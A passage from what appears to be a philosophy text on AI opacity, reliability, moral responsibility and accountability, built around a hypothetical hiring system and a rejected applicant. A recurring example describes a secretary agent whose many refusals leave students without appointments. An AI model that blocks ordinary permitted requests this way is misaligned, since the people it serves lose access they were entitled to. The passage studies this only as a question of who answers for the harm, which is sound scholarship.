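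However, Karny and colleagues compared people's predictions with scores computed from the model's internal activity as it read the instructions, not with what the chatbots went on to say. In a separate check, these scores tracked the intended level of empathy or toxicity well, flattery moderately well, and the tendency to make things up poorly. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the scores. A stronger test would have people predict the chatbot's replies to particular messages.

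There is more to predict when an AI system is an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, counts an agent's actions, such as searching the web or running code, as part of its behaviour. It also says that an engineer who knew everything about a language model's architecture and training data might still be unable to predict its responses in different situations. If that is right, even an expert engineer's predictions need to be tested.

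Experiments on how people predict agents have so far used agents much simpler than the Secretary Agent. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), participants watched three runs of an agent moving about a small grid, then saw the beginning of another run and predicted the agent's next five steps. Some of these agents followed a fixed script, unlike the Secretary Agent, which also takes far more than five steps in a morning.

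An examiner could extend the method by showing the research leader the agent's log for Monday to Wednesday, then asking her to predict how the agent will answer a particular student on Thursday and how many students will have appointments by Friday. She might predict every reply correctly and still be surprised by the total, because each refusal looks reasonable and she has never considered them together.

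### Why the abilities come apart

The tests call for different knowledge. Knowing a reliable correlation may be enough to predict the hiring system's outputs, but not to predict the effect of a change. To spot a wrong output, the manager also has to know about the job. He might predict every rank and still see nothing wrong with marking applicants down for a career gap. An experienced recruiter who has never used the system might notice at once that it has put an excellent applicant last. Neither of them may know enough about the software to find the fault that caused that ranking.

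If a manager's job is to catch bad rankings, the company should test him on bad rankings. People who do well on one test may also tend to do well on the others, as happens with school subjects, and the company could find out by giving all the tests to the same people. But a general tendency would be weak evidence about one particular manager. His test should include unusual applicants, since the apartment experiments found trouble only with unusual cases. The company should not tell him which applicants to look at, because a warning like that was enough to change the results.

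The manager's confidence cannot replace these tests. Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident while their predictions barely improved, and Steyvers and colleagues' participants were reassured by the length of an explanation alone. A company can still ask the manager how sure he is of each answer, as long as it compares his confidence with his results. If he is no surer when he is right than when he is wrong, his confidence is no reason to trust a ranking. Even a good score shows only that he can catch errors in a test. Whether overseers catch them in their daily work is a separate question, covered in the discussion of meaningful human control.

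## Whether proven reliability can replace understanding

A company might ask why its hiring manager should have to understand the ranking system at all, if the system's recommendations turn out to be right. Reliability, in this debate, is the share of cases of a stated kind in which a system gives the right output. The argument for being content with it goes roughly as follows:

1. People may rely on a method that they know to be reliable for the kind of case in front of them, even if nobody knows how it works.
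2. Testing can show that an AI system is reliable for a kind of case without giving anyone insight into its workings.
3. So opacity is no bar to relying on an AI system that has passed such tests.

### Aspirin and espresso

The philosopher Alex London defended this view for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. As Buijsman (2026) reports in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, London concludes that where doctors know little about underlying causes, putting explainability before accuracy can harm patients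 whose diseases go undiagnosed.

Some writers call the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which may then go unused and bring no benefit.

Maya Krishnan, who objected to defining interpretability by people's abilities, also rejects three common reasons for demanding it. In Buijsman's summary, she argues that decision-makers don't need an explanation to be justified in believing an output, because a reliable process is enough. Auditors don't need one to find discrimination, because they can compare outcomes between groups. And when a person disagrees with a system's output, she thinks knowing which features the system used is enough.

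The most developed version of the view is *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek (2018) set out in *Grounds for trust*. They start from Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that tomorrow's will be good too, whereas a good one from an unreliable machine was just luck. Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations and name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

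- checks that the program computes what its designers intended and that its results match observations;
- agreement between models built in different ways;
- the past successes and failures of similar methods;
- expert knowledge.

Goldman does not require people to know that the process they rely on is reliable. Durán and Formanek do expect scientists to have reasons for trusting their checks, though they admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

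### A classifier that was 95% accurate

A network may score highly on a test and still be unreliable. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, of which roughly 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the network classified about 95% correctly. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that a face does not show.

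There is also a statistical reason for caution. About 40% of the photographs showed people who were convicted or wanted. If the network is right about 95% of them and 95% of everyone else, about 93% of the people it labelled criminal were convicted or wanted. In a town of 10,000 with 100 such people, it would correctly label 95 of them criminal but wrongly label 495 others, so only 16% of its criminal labels would be right.

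Durán's answer keeps the first premise but makes it more demanding. He asks for expert knowledge of crime, not of the network's weights, so people can still rely on a system without knowing how it works inside. But they need to understand the subject well enough to judge how much a test result shows.

### Fifty applicants with foreign diplomas

Suppose the company has a panel of experienced recruiters interview 1,000 applicants and finds that the hiring system's recommendation was right for 960 of them. Fifty of the applicants have foreign diplomas, and the system was wrong about 20 of them, half of its 40 mistakes. Its reliability is 96% overall, but 60% for applicants with foreign diplomas and about 98% for everyone else.

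If April has a foreign diploma, the company has to decide which figure applies to her. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, which Hans Reichenbach described in 1949. One person belongs to many groups, and each group may give a different probability. Using everything the company knows about April would not help because, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out, a group that specific would contain too few people for statistics. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that there is no real problem, because people can choose a prediction method that has worked well on the groups they care about. Here the 60% is clearly the better guide, since the company would expect two mistakes in fifty cases at the overall error rate, and there were twenty. But the company has to know that this group matters before it can use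 the figure.

It could find out without looking inside the network. If the files record 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, a program can compare the error rates of all 40 groups, and foreign diplomas will stand out. Krishnan is right about this much. But the search works only if the files record where a diploma came from, and it becomes hard when the errors depend on a combination of facts. Twenty facts define almost 3.5 billion possible groups, since each fact can be required, excluded or ignored. Many small groups will have high error rates by chance. Even if the system's mistakes were spread at random, about 15 in every 1,000 groups of five applicants would contain at least two mistakes.

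An auditor therefore needs some idea of where to look first. A recruiter may know that countries grade differently, and an engineer may discover that the system treats every higher number as a better grade, although 1 is the best grade in Germany. The engineer can then expect the same problem with Austrian diplomas, which also use 1 as the best grade. Test results alone would not show this if no Austrians applied during the test.

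### Past cases and new ones

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) notes that if someone believes a model's outputs, they will be right as often as the model is accurate "over the relevant set of situations". That set can change. If the share of applicants with foreign diplomas rises from 5% to 40% and nothing else changes, the hiring system's reliability drops from 96% to about 83%. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. He thinks this explains the difficulties of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which did well in the United States but whose recommendations often differed from those of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

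A model that reliably answers one question may be unreliable for another, even about the same people. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, discusses the pneumonia patients with asthma, who did well because they went straight into intensive care. Researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home, and a neural network was the most accurate model. But they had assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a low risk at home. This was dangerously wrong for patients with asthma, and further tests of the same kind would only have confirmed that the network was accurate. The researchers noticed the problem when a simpler model, trained on the same data, produced a readable rule that linked asthma to low risk. They inferred that the network had probably learned something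 similar, and decided not to use it.

A defender of reliability can say that the researchers tested the wrong thing. A trial in which some patients were actually sent home would have exposed the mistake, but reading the rule was quicker and did not risk patients' lives.

This case also weakens the comparison with aspirin. Drug trials measure what happens when patients take the drug, whereas an accuracy test measures whether a system's outputs match answers that somebody already has. The equivalent of a tested drug is an AI system whose use has improved results in a trial. Hospitals can run such trials, but employers would find it harder because they rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

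### When to defer

Suppose the hiring manager judges 80% of applicants correctly on his own, the system judges 96% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 224 times, and the system will be right in 192 of these. If he always defers to it, he gets 960 cases right. If he follows his own judgement in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, he gets about 880 right.

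This is a version of what philosophers call the track-record argument. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, explains how it could support letting a reliable system's output *replace* one's own reasons. He rejects that conclusion and proposes that people defer by default but hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
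- an equally reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has a relevant reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

If the manager knows about the foreign diplomas, he does better by judging those fifty applicants himself. He gets about 40 of them right instead of 30, which raises his total to 970. The fourth exception is riskier, because someone who overrates his own reasons will use it constantly. Applying it well also requires knowing what information the system received.

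Lange thinks errors are harder to notice in AI systems than in human experts, who hesitate, contradict themselves or visibly break the rules of their field. This is true of a system that only prints a 10 beside April's name, but it is too sweeping for language models, which can express doubt. Steyvers and colleagues found that people respond sensibly when the models do this.

These signs of error are relevant to London's charge that people apply a double standard when they demand explanations from machines, although doctors often can't explain their own decisions. The charge is fair against anyone who demands a complete account of a network's workings, since nobody demands such an account of the manager. It is less convincing against a demand for reasons that others can check. People confabulate, but their colleagues often know enough about the work to reconstruct what they were thinking.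 It is also fair to test machines more strictly because a vendor may sell the same faulty system to a hundred companies, while a manager who misreads German grades harms the applicants to only one.

### The people who use the system

London's argument assumes that a more accurate system leads to better decisions. Buijsman objects that in high-risk settings a person usually makes the final decision, and people often rely on AI systems too little or too much. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those given an 85% accurate system did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, and spent less time and effort on the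 task.

Buijsman infers that concern for outcomes is itself a reason to want explainable systems. A good explanation would help people see when to follow an output, help applicants contest mistakes, and help developers fix them.

The experiments show that a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. They are weaker evidence that explanations help. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have done little or nothing to improve people's decisions, but he argues that they don't improve understanding either, so these results don't show what real understanding would do. A few explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check have reduced overreliance. London could accept all of this and ask for tests of the manager and the system together. He could also point out that the hotel system would have done far better with no human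 involved.

Buijsman grants that the argument from outcomes does not count against an opaque system that still produces better results after all these difficulties. He also describes ways of using opaque systems that avoid the problem. At one health insurer, a system automatically pays the claims it scores highly, and an employee judges all the others without its help. Nobody has to explain an approval, and every refusal comes from a person who can give reasons for it. This arrangement would be harder to copy in hiring, because each interview the system awards automatically may leave one fewer for the other applicants.

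### How values change the question

How much evidence is enough also depends on what happens if the system is wrong. Sullivan argues that value judgements partly determine how serious a problem opacity is. She compares a parole system with a medical one. Both use a person's postcode to estimate risk, and they could be equally accurate and equally opaque. A doctor can reasonably offer someone extra cancer screening because people in the area have higher rates of cancer. But a judge who refuses parole because of the crime rate in a prisoner's neighbourhood owes the prisoner a better reason, since the prisoner can fairly object that the decision should depend on what he himself would do.

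Personal circumstances matter too. In another of Sullivan's examples, Zoe and Thijs receive apartment listings chosen for "users like you". Thijs is in no hurry and doesn't belong to a group that such systems often disadvantage. Zoe needs a home quickly and fears that the system is filtering by nationality. Sullivan concludes that Zoe must be able to answer more questions about the system than Thijs to count as *understanding* why she sees those listings. It seems more natural to say that they understand equally well but Zoe needs to understand more. Either way, a company cannot determine how much opacity is acceptable by measuring accuracy alone.

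If the system has proved reliable on applicants like the one in front of him, and he sees no sign of error, the manager may reasonably believe its recommendation even though he can't explain it. Buijsman distinguishes this from being justified in using the system to make decisions about people. When April asks why the company rejected her, the test results explain why the manager trusted the system, but they give her no reason specific to her application. They also don't determine who should answer for her rejection if it was one of the forty mistakes. It could be the manager who followed the recommendation, the company that never checked foreign diplomas, or the vendor whose software misread her grades. Whether any of them deserves blame depends partly on what they knew or should have known.

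## What a person must know to be morally responsible

Suppose April's rejection was one of the forty mistakes. She has a German diploma, the system misread her excellent grades as poor, and the manager followed its recommendation without knowing this. Whether it is fair to blame him depends on two conditions that philosophers have discussed since antiquity.

### Control and knowledge

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people earn praise and blame for what they do voluntarily, and that they act involuntarily when they act under compulsion or through ignorance. Modern philosophers have turned these exceptions into requirements. To be morally responsible for an action, a person must have had enough control over it (the *control condition*) and must have known, or should have known, the relevant facts (the *epistemic condition*). For example, a manager lacks control if he rejects April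 because someone is threatening him, and lacks knowledge if he rejects her because the software garbled her grades.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known modern account of control in 1998. On their view, a person controls an action if it comes from her own way of making decisions and that way responds to reasons, even if she couldn't have brought about a different result. For example, if the manager rejects April because he dislikes her accent, he controls his decision even if his boss would have overruled him had he invited her. Fischer and Ravizza treat knowledge as a separate requirement, which is the orthodox view according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. Other philosophers count knowledge as part of control, since a person can hardly aim for or avoid something she is unaware of.

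The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may have to be aware of: what she is doing, what makes it wrong, what its consequences will be, and what she could do instead. A single action fits many descriptions, and a person may be aware of only some of them. Someone who flips a switch and electrocutes a neighbour through an undetectable wiring fault knows that she is turning on the light but not that she is electrocuting anyone. Similarly, the manager knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is rejecting her because of a misread grade.

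Moral responsibility requires slightly less than knowledge. In an example from Gideon Rosen, Dorfman buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, and kills his wife with it. Because he had so little reason to trust the chemist, he didn't *know* it was arsenic, but that doesn't excuse him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that philosophers tend to write about awareness or true belief instead, partly because of such cases. A manager who correctly believes, because of a rumour, that the system marks down foreigners can't excuse himself by saying he had no proof.

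### When ignorance is a fault

Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for drunken offenders, because they could have stayed sober. He adds that people who are ignorant through carelessness also deserve punishment, since they could have taken care. Philosophers call this *culpable ignorance*. Holly Smith calls the earlier act or omission that causes the ignorance a "benighting act". If the vendor's manual warned about foreign grades and the manager threw it away unread, throwing it away was his benighting act, and any blame he deserves for April's rejection derives from it.

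Michael Zimmerman and Rosen argue that the same test applies to his throwing the manual away. Either he knew that this was wrong, or he was ignorant of that too and is to blame only if he was to blame for whatever caused his ignorance. His blame must therefore trace back to an act that he performed while consciously believing it was wrong. He probably just thought that manuals were a waste of time. If so, on this argument he is not to blame, and neither are a great many other wrongdoers.

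Most philosophers think this argument goes wrong somewhere, but they disagree about where. Some say the belief need not be conscious at the time, so it may be enough that the manager knew manuals contain warnings, even if he wasn't thinking about it. William FitzPatrick blames people whose ignorance comes from faults such as arrogance or laziness, if they could reasonably have been expected to do better. Neil Levy objects that it isn't reasonable to expect someone to correct a fault that he doesn't recognise as one. Alexander Guerrero holds that a person who is unsure whether an act is wrong can be to blame for going ahead, even if his uncertainty is not his fault, because people morally ought to hold back when an action might do harm.

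Guerrero's reply is especially useful for AI because people who buy an opaque system usually know that they don't understand it. We can therefore ask directly whether it was reasonable for them to go ahead knowing this, without tracing their ignorance back through a series of earlier acts.

A manager may also know that the system marks down mothers for their career gaps and see nothing wrong with that. Aristotle pardons only people who are ignorant of the circumstances of their action, so he would not excuse this manager. Rosen thinks that moral ignorance excuses too, as long as the person is not to blame for it.

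### The responsibility-gap argument

A responsibility gap occurs when someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no person meets the conditions for blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the idea. Matthias begins with ordinary machines, where the operator knows from the manual what the machine will do. She therefore takes responsibility for it by running it as instructed, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. Similarly, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

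Matthias thinks that machines that learn during use upset this division. He imagines a robot pet that discovers that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents chose the gallop. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody can foresee or control what a learning machine will do.
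3. The machine is not itself responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, society bears the cost. He fears that learning machines will make such cases much more common, and he thinks it unrealistic to expect people to give the machines up.

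Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007 but drew a different conclusion. He imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers warned that it might make unexpected choices, the commanding officer neither ordered nor could have predicted the attack, and it makes no sense to punish a machine that can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons. Matthias dismisses the option of not using such machines too quickly. An army can choose not to deploy a weapon, and employers can hire people without neural networks, as they did for a long time.

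### Foreseeing a kind of harm

The argument's first premise is ambiguous because a person can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular event. Philosophers disagree about how specific the foresight has to be. Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas require a belief about exactly the kind of event that occurred, whereas Fischer and Neal Tognazzini accept a more general one. The general requirement seems better, because otherwise a drunk driver who hit a cyclist could defend himself by saying he had expected to hit only a lamp post. Under the general requirement, the manufacturer of a robot that changes its own gait can foresee that it will sometimes hit someone, even if nobody at the company has thought that it might gallop.

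Matthias considers this reply in a footnote. He says that even if we know that 97% of elevators run close to their best, a given elevator may still fail, so the figure doesn't help to settle who is responsible. Such figures don't identify the failures in advance, but people who impose risks on others rarely know whom they will harm, and this ignorance does not normally excuse them.

General foresight is not enough for blame, though. The company knew from its test that the system would misjudge some applicants, but the manager would have misjudged many more. If the company also checked for groups that fare badly, using the system may have been the best choice available, and the remaining mistakes may be nobody's fault. A gap therefore remains in some cases, but it comes from a lack of wrongdoing rather than the lack of foresight Matthias describes.

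The second premise is too sweeping. Matthias mainly discusses machines that keep learning while people use them, and many systems don't learn during use. The hiring network's weights stay the same until someone retrains it, so auditors can test it until then. They may still miss things, for example because companies often have no data on applicants' sexual orientation. Knowledge can also be divided between people. Perhaps only the vendor knows how the software reads grades, and only the company knows that it recruits in Germany.

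Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so using a system that one doesn't understand is not negligent in itself. Doctors who prescribed aspirin before 1970 didn't know how it worked, but that didn't make them negligent. Understanding a system is only one way of being careful. A company can also test the system on different groups, introduce it gradually and let people appeal its decisions. A company that does none of this is negligent even if its engineers understand the network perfectly. The less a company understands its system, the more of these precautions it needs, because it is less able to predict where the system will fail. Matthias grants that an elevator company might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without a proper warning. He calls this a different point, but it may be the one that matters to anyone harmed by the elevator.

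### Whether a machine could be responsible

*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) describes a fully automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car without it. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, because they only carried out a program that allowed for such changes. But he also thinks it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible for the new design. Starting a machine shows only that a human caused what followed, and the two conditions require more than that.

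Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that societies could give some AI agents a legal status that allows courts to sanction them. They draw on maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship to pay for the harm it caused, even though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. This could be useful if an agent has outlived its owner and still earns money. It would do less for April, who might get compensation from the sale of the vendor's software, but no admission from anyone that they had wronged her. Leibo and colleagues might not accept this contrast, since they regard moral personhood, like legal personhood, as a status that communities confer.

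### Finding out afterwards

Suppose engineers discover the problem with German grades a month after April's rejection. The discovery doesn't make the manager guilty in retrospect, because his responsibility depends on what he knew or should have known when he decided. But it may show that somebody should have known. If the engineers found the fault in ten minutes by entering one German diploma, the vendor can hardly claim that nobody could have found it. Once the company knows about the fault, it can no longer claim it didn't know when it rejects the next German applicant.

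After a failure, people expect an account of what happened, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex systems make such an account harder to give. Some apparent responsibility gaps may therefore be cases where someone is to blame but nobody can find out who.

### Four gaps and two sceptics

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the debate had run together four different gaps:

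- In a *culpability gap*, nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain their own part in what happened to those who ask.
- In a *public accountability gap*, officials can't explain a decision to the public.
- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable to fulfil it.

Matthias's argument is about culpability. The accountability gaps depend more directly on understanding, so a good explanation of April's rank could help close them even if nobody was to blame for the rank.

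Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argued in 2021 that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that takes several forms and can adapt to new kinds of machine. Peter Königs is sceptical because he thinks believers in the gap have not made clear when it occurs, and he doubts that it would be as harmful as they suppose.

There are at least two reasons to care whether anyone is to blame. One is that people who expect blame tend to be more careful, although fines and lost customers can have the same effect. The other is justice. A woman whose house is destroyed by a storm has no grounds to complain that nobody is to blame. April's case seems different because people built the system that harmed her, chose it and profited from it, and she may reasonably want one of them to admit that they wronged her. This is a good reason to look hard for someone at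 fault, but not to blame someone if everyone involved took proper care.

### Whether the manager needs the system's reasons

One way to avoid a responsibility gap is to leave the final decision to a person. Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith argued in 2022 that this often works only if the person also learns the system's reasons. In their version of April's case, she is a Black woman, and the system ranks her low because of her race and sex. The manager reasonably trusts the system because a reputable body has accredited it. He knows he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know he is discriminating against her, so he isn't to blame for the discrimination. If the system had told him that her university and postcode counted heavily against her, he might have noticed that the university was historically Black and become suspicious.

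In a second case, the manager puts April among his top three for good but not conclusive reasons, while the system ranks her outside the top three. The system may be biased, or its ranking may reflect the fact that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. The four philosophers say that since the manager can't tell which, either decision would be arbitrary, and he wouldn't be directly responsible for it. This leaves the company with a dilemma, because advice is worth having only if it can change the manager's mind, and those are the cases where unexplained advice undermines his responsibility.

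The manager needs an explanation that gives the system's motivating reasons, meaning the information that led to the recommendation, which way each piece counted, and how strongly. "Reasons" is used loosely here and doesn't imply awareness. A counterfactual explanation may not be enough. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the system reports that April would have ranked higher without the bribe. That report doesn't show whether the system ignored her degree because of the bribe, treated the bribe as a sign of bad character, or did both. The manager might agree with one of these judgements and reject the other.

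"Arbitrary" seems too strong for the second case. If the system has a much better track record than the manager, he has a good reason to follow it, even without an explanation. But that record can't assure him that he isn't wronging April in particular, so the argument is more convincing about discrimination than about picking the best candidate. In the second case, the manager also knows that such systems can have hidden biases, so by Guerrero's standard he might be to blame for taking the risk.

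The proposal also depends on the quality of the explanation. If the explanation listed April's qualifications but left out the effect of her race, the manager would be as ignorant as before and probably more confident.

### Answering without being at fault

Kiener, one of the philosophers behind the Secretary Agent example, argues that people can become answerable for harm caused by an AI system simply by declaring themselves answerable, much as they can give permission by saying so. They can do this even after the harm has occurred. A person is answerable when others can properly demand their reasons for what happened. This doesn't imply blame, and Kiener rejects the idea that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon might do.

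There may be no volunteers, so Baum and colleagues apply another of Kiener's ideas, *strict moral answerability*, to AI agents. It requires neither a volunteer nor a fault. The term comes from law, where an offence is strict if someone can be guilty of it without intention, recklessness or negligence. The research leader's role obliges her to guard against certain harms, such as neglecting her students or leaking colleagues' manuscripts. If the agent causes such a harm, the people affected may demand an answer from her, however careful she was.

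She can answer in several ways. She might *justify* the refusals by showing that the earlier commitments did matter more. She might *excuse* herself by admitting that her instructions should have protected time for students, but explaining why she couldn't reasonably have been expected to see this. She might also show that the harm lay outside her duties, or apologise. She can be blamed only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. The students are entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent took into account.

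David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for something only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that the research leader may have had no chance to stop a particular leak, but she did have a chance to take precautions against leaks in general, which is a way of responding to the reasons against them. This reply relies on the same general kind of foresight as the objection to Matthias's first premise, so it works for leaks and neglected students but less well for a kind of harm that nobody had thought of.

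If the agent also failed to follow clear instructions, its provider is answerable too. Each party is answerable for the whole harm, because one party's responsibility does not reduce another's. Baum and colleagues conclude that their account is more likely to produce too many answerable parties than too few.

Another objection concerns *moral luck*, the influence of things outside a person's control on how others judge her. Suppose two research leaders give their agents equally careful instructions, but only one gets a flood of late requests from students, so only she has to explain herself. Baum and colleagues reply that both were answerable for this kind of harm all along, and that bad luck doesn't make careful instructions careless. The unlucky leader can still give an excuse. They add that accepting some luck is part of having any role. The reply is reasonable as long as people only ask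 her for reasons, though facing angry students is a burden that the other leader escapes. It would be much weaker if people also punished her.

Strict answerability therefore ensures that April or a student has someone to question, but it does not mean that anyone deserves blame. If everyone involved was careful, the culpability gap remains. Liability, or who must pay for the harm, is a separate question.

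### Moral crumple zones

People can also blame someone who doesn't deserve it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. The operator protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

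The hiring manager could easily end up in this position. Suppose the company gives him 300 rankings a day without explaining them and expects him to approve nearly all of them. When a journalist finds that the system discriminates, the company points out that a human made every decision. He did, but he had neither the information nor the time to spot the discrimination, so he met neither condition very well.

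This is a danger for any proposal to keep a person in charge so that someone is responsible. Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith guard against it by requiring that the person also receive the system's reasons, but a company might find it cheaper to supply only the person. Even with the reasons, the person would need time to read them and real authority to disagree. If anyone deserves blame for the 300 rankings, it is more likely to be whoever designed the manager's job, because they could have worked out that an eight-hour day leaves him 96 seconds for each applicant.

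## Accountability when an AI system causes harm

April may want somebody to explain her rejection, somebody else to judge the explanation, and perhaps compensation, whether or not anyone deserves blame. These are matters of accountability, which political scientists treat as a relation between two parties.

### An actor and a forum

Under an influential definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, an *actor* is accountable to a *forum* if the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliamentary committee or a journalist. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes the forum as able to request information, discuss it with the actor, and impose sanctions. Kun points out that people can do none of this with many of today's AI systems, but the actor need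 not be the system. If April takes the company to an employment tribunal, the company is the actor and the tribunal is the forum.

Accountability is easily confused with responsibility, liability and transparency. Someone can be responsible for an event without being accountable for it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) quotes Melvin Dubnick's example of two people who meet and marry because a third did not take the empty seat between them on a bus. Nobody will call the third person to account for the marriage. A company director, however, may have to account for a ranking system she never saw. Liability, the obligation to compensate, is only one of the consequences that a forum, the body to which an account is owed, can impose. A vendor could also be transparent enough to publish every weight in its network and still owe nobody an answer. To avoid this confusion, *LAAF* (2026), a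 framework for language-model applications, asks anyone who calls for accountability to specify to whom it is owed, on what grounds, against what standards and with what consequences.

The standards are easy to overlook. Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, argues that public discussion focuses too much on algorithms and their opacity, and that accountability is a social practice that also needs shared beliefs and norms. If nobody has settled how much testing an employer owes to applicants with foreign diplomas, the company could tell the tribunal everything about how it tested the hiring system and the tribunal still wouldn't know whether to object.

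The strict answerability that Baum and colleagues defend entitles the Secretary Agent's students to an answer from the research leader. Accountability adds a third party who can reject a bad answer and do something about it.

### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and named four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), revises those barriers for machine learning.

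The first barrier is *many hands*. Several teams write a piece of software, which depends on other companies' software and on hardware that can fail. Machine learning involves even more people. One team may have chosen the past applications used to train April's hiring system, another may have trained the network, and a third may have written the program that reads the files. The vendor may also have started from a large technology company's general-purpose model. It can even be unclear who has grounds for complaint. The system was wrong about 20 of the 50 applicants with foreign diplomas, but it exposed all 50 to the higher risk. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

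Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard that nobody can prevent. This excuse has become more plausible because a statistical model will make mistakes even if everyone builds it properly. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers can dismiss any particular mistake as one of the expected 6%. But the excuse has limits, which outsiders can check without examining the network's internals. Among 1,000 patients like those in the original test, the detector should make about 60 mistakes. If it makes 90, bad luck is unlikely to be the explanation, since it would produce that many less than once in a thousand such groups. Finding out what caused the extra mistakes may be harder.

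People can also use the computer as a *scapegoat*, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues dislike the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" for a similar reason, since it directs attention to the technology and away from its developers, owners and operators. The last barrier is *ownership without liability*, in which software companies keep the rights to their products but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for the harm.

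Opacity explains only some of these problems. Even a scoring rule that is easy to read could be the work of many people, contain bugs, be blamed in place of the people responsible, and carry a disclaimer.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, is more optimistic about the problem of many hands. He points out that before any machine learning system is trained, a person has specified its objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. He proposes following the chain of deliberate design decisions from there, and assigning more responsibility to people whose intentions were more specific and whose results were more foreseeable. This is a good way to identify people to question, but it is less helpful for a fault that nobody intended. "Match the company's past decisions" is a specific human objective, but it includes nothing about German grades. Hilbert acknowledges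 that his approach leaves gaps, including how to prove fault inside an opaque model and how to divide responsibility when many people build one system.

### Who is to blame and who must pay

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* separates two questions that people often ask together: who is to blame for a harm, and who has to compensate the victim. It argues that they require different information and that answering one does not answer the other.

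The answers can differ. If the law makes vendors pay for any harm from a defective product, a vendor that took every reasonable precaution still owes April money. Now suppose the manager knew about the German grades and rejected April anyway, but she had accepted a better job that morning. He is to blame, but there may be no loss to compensate.

What each question requires someone to find out, and whether an opaque network gets in the way, can be set out for April's case.

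| What someone has to find out | Needed for blame? | Needed for compensation? | Does opacity get in the way? |
|---|---|---|---|
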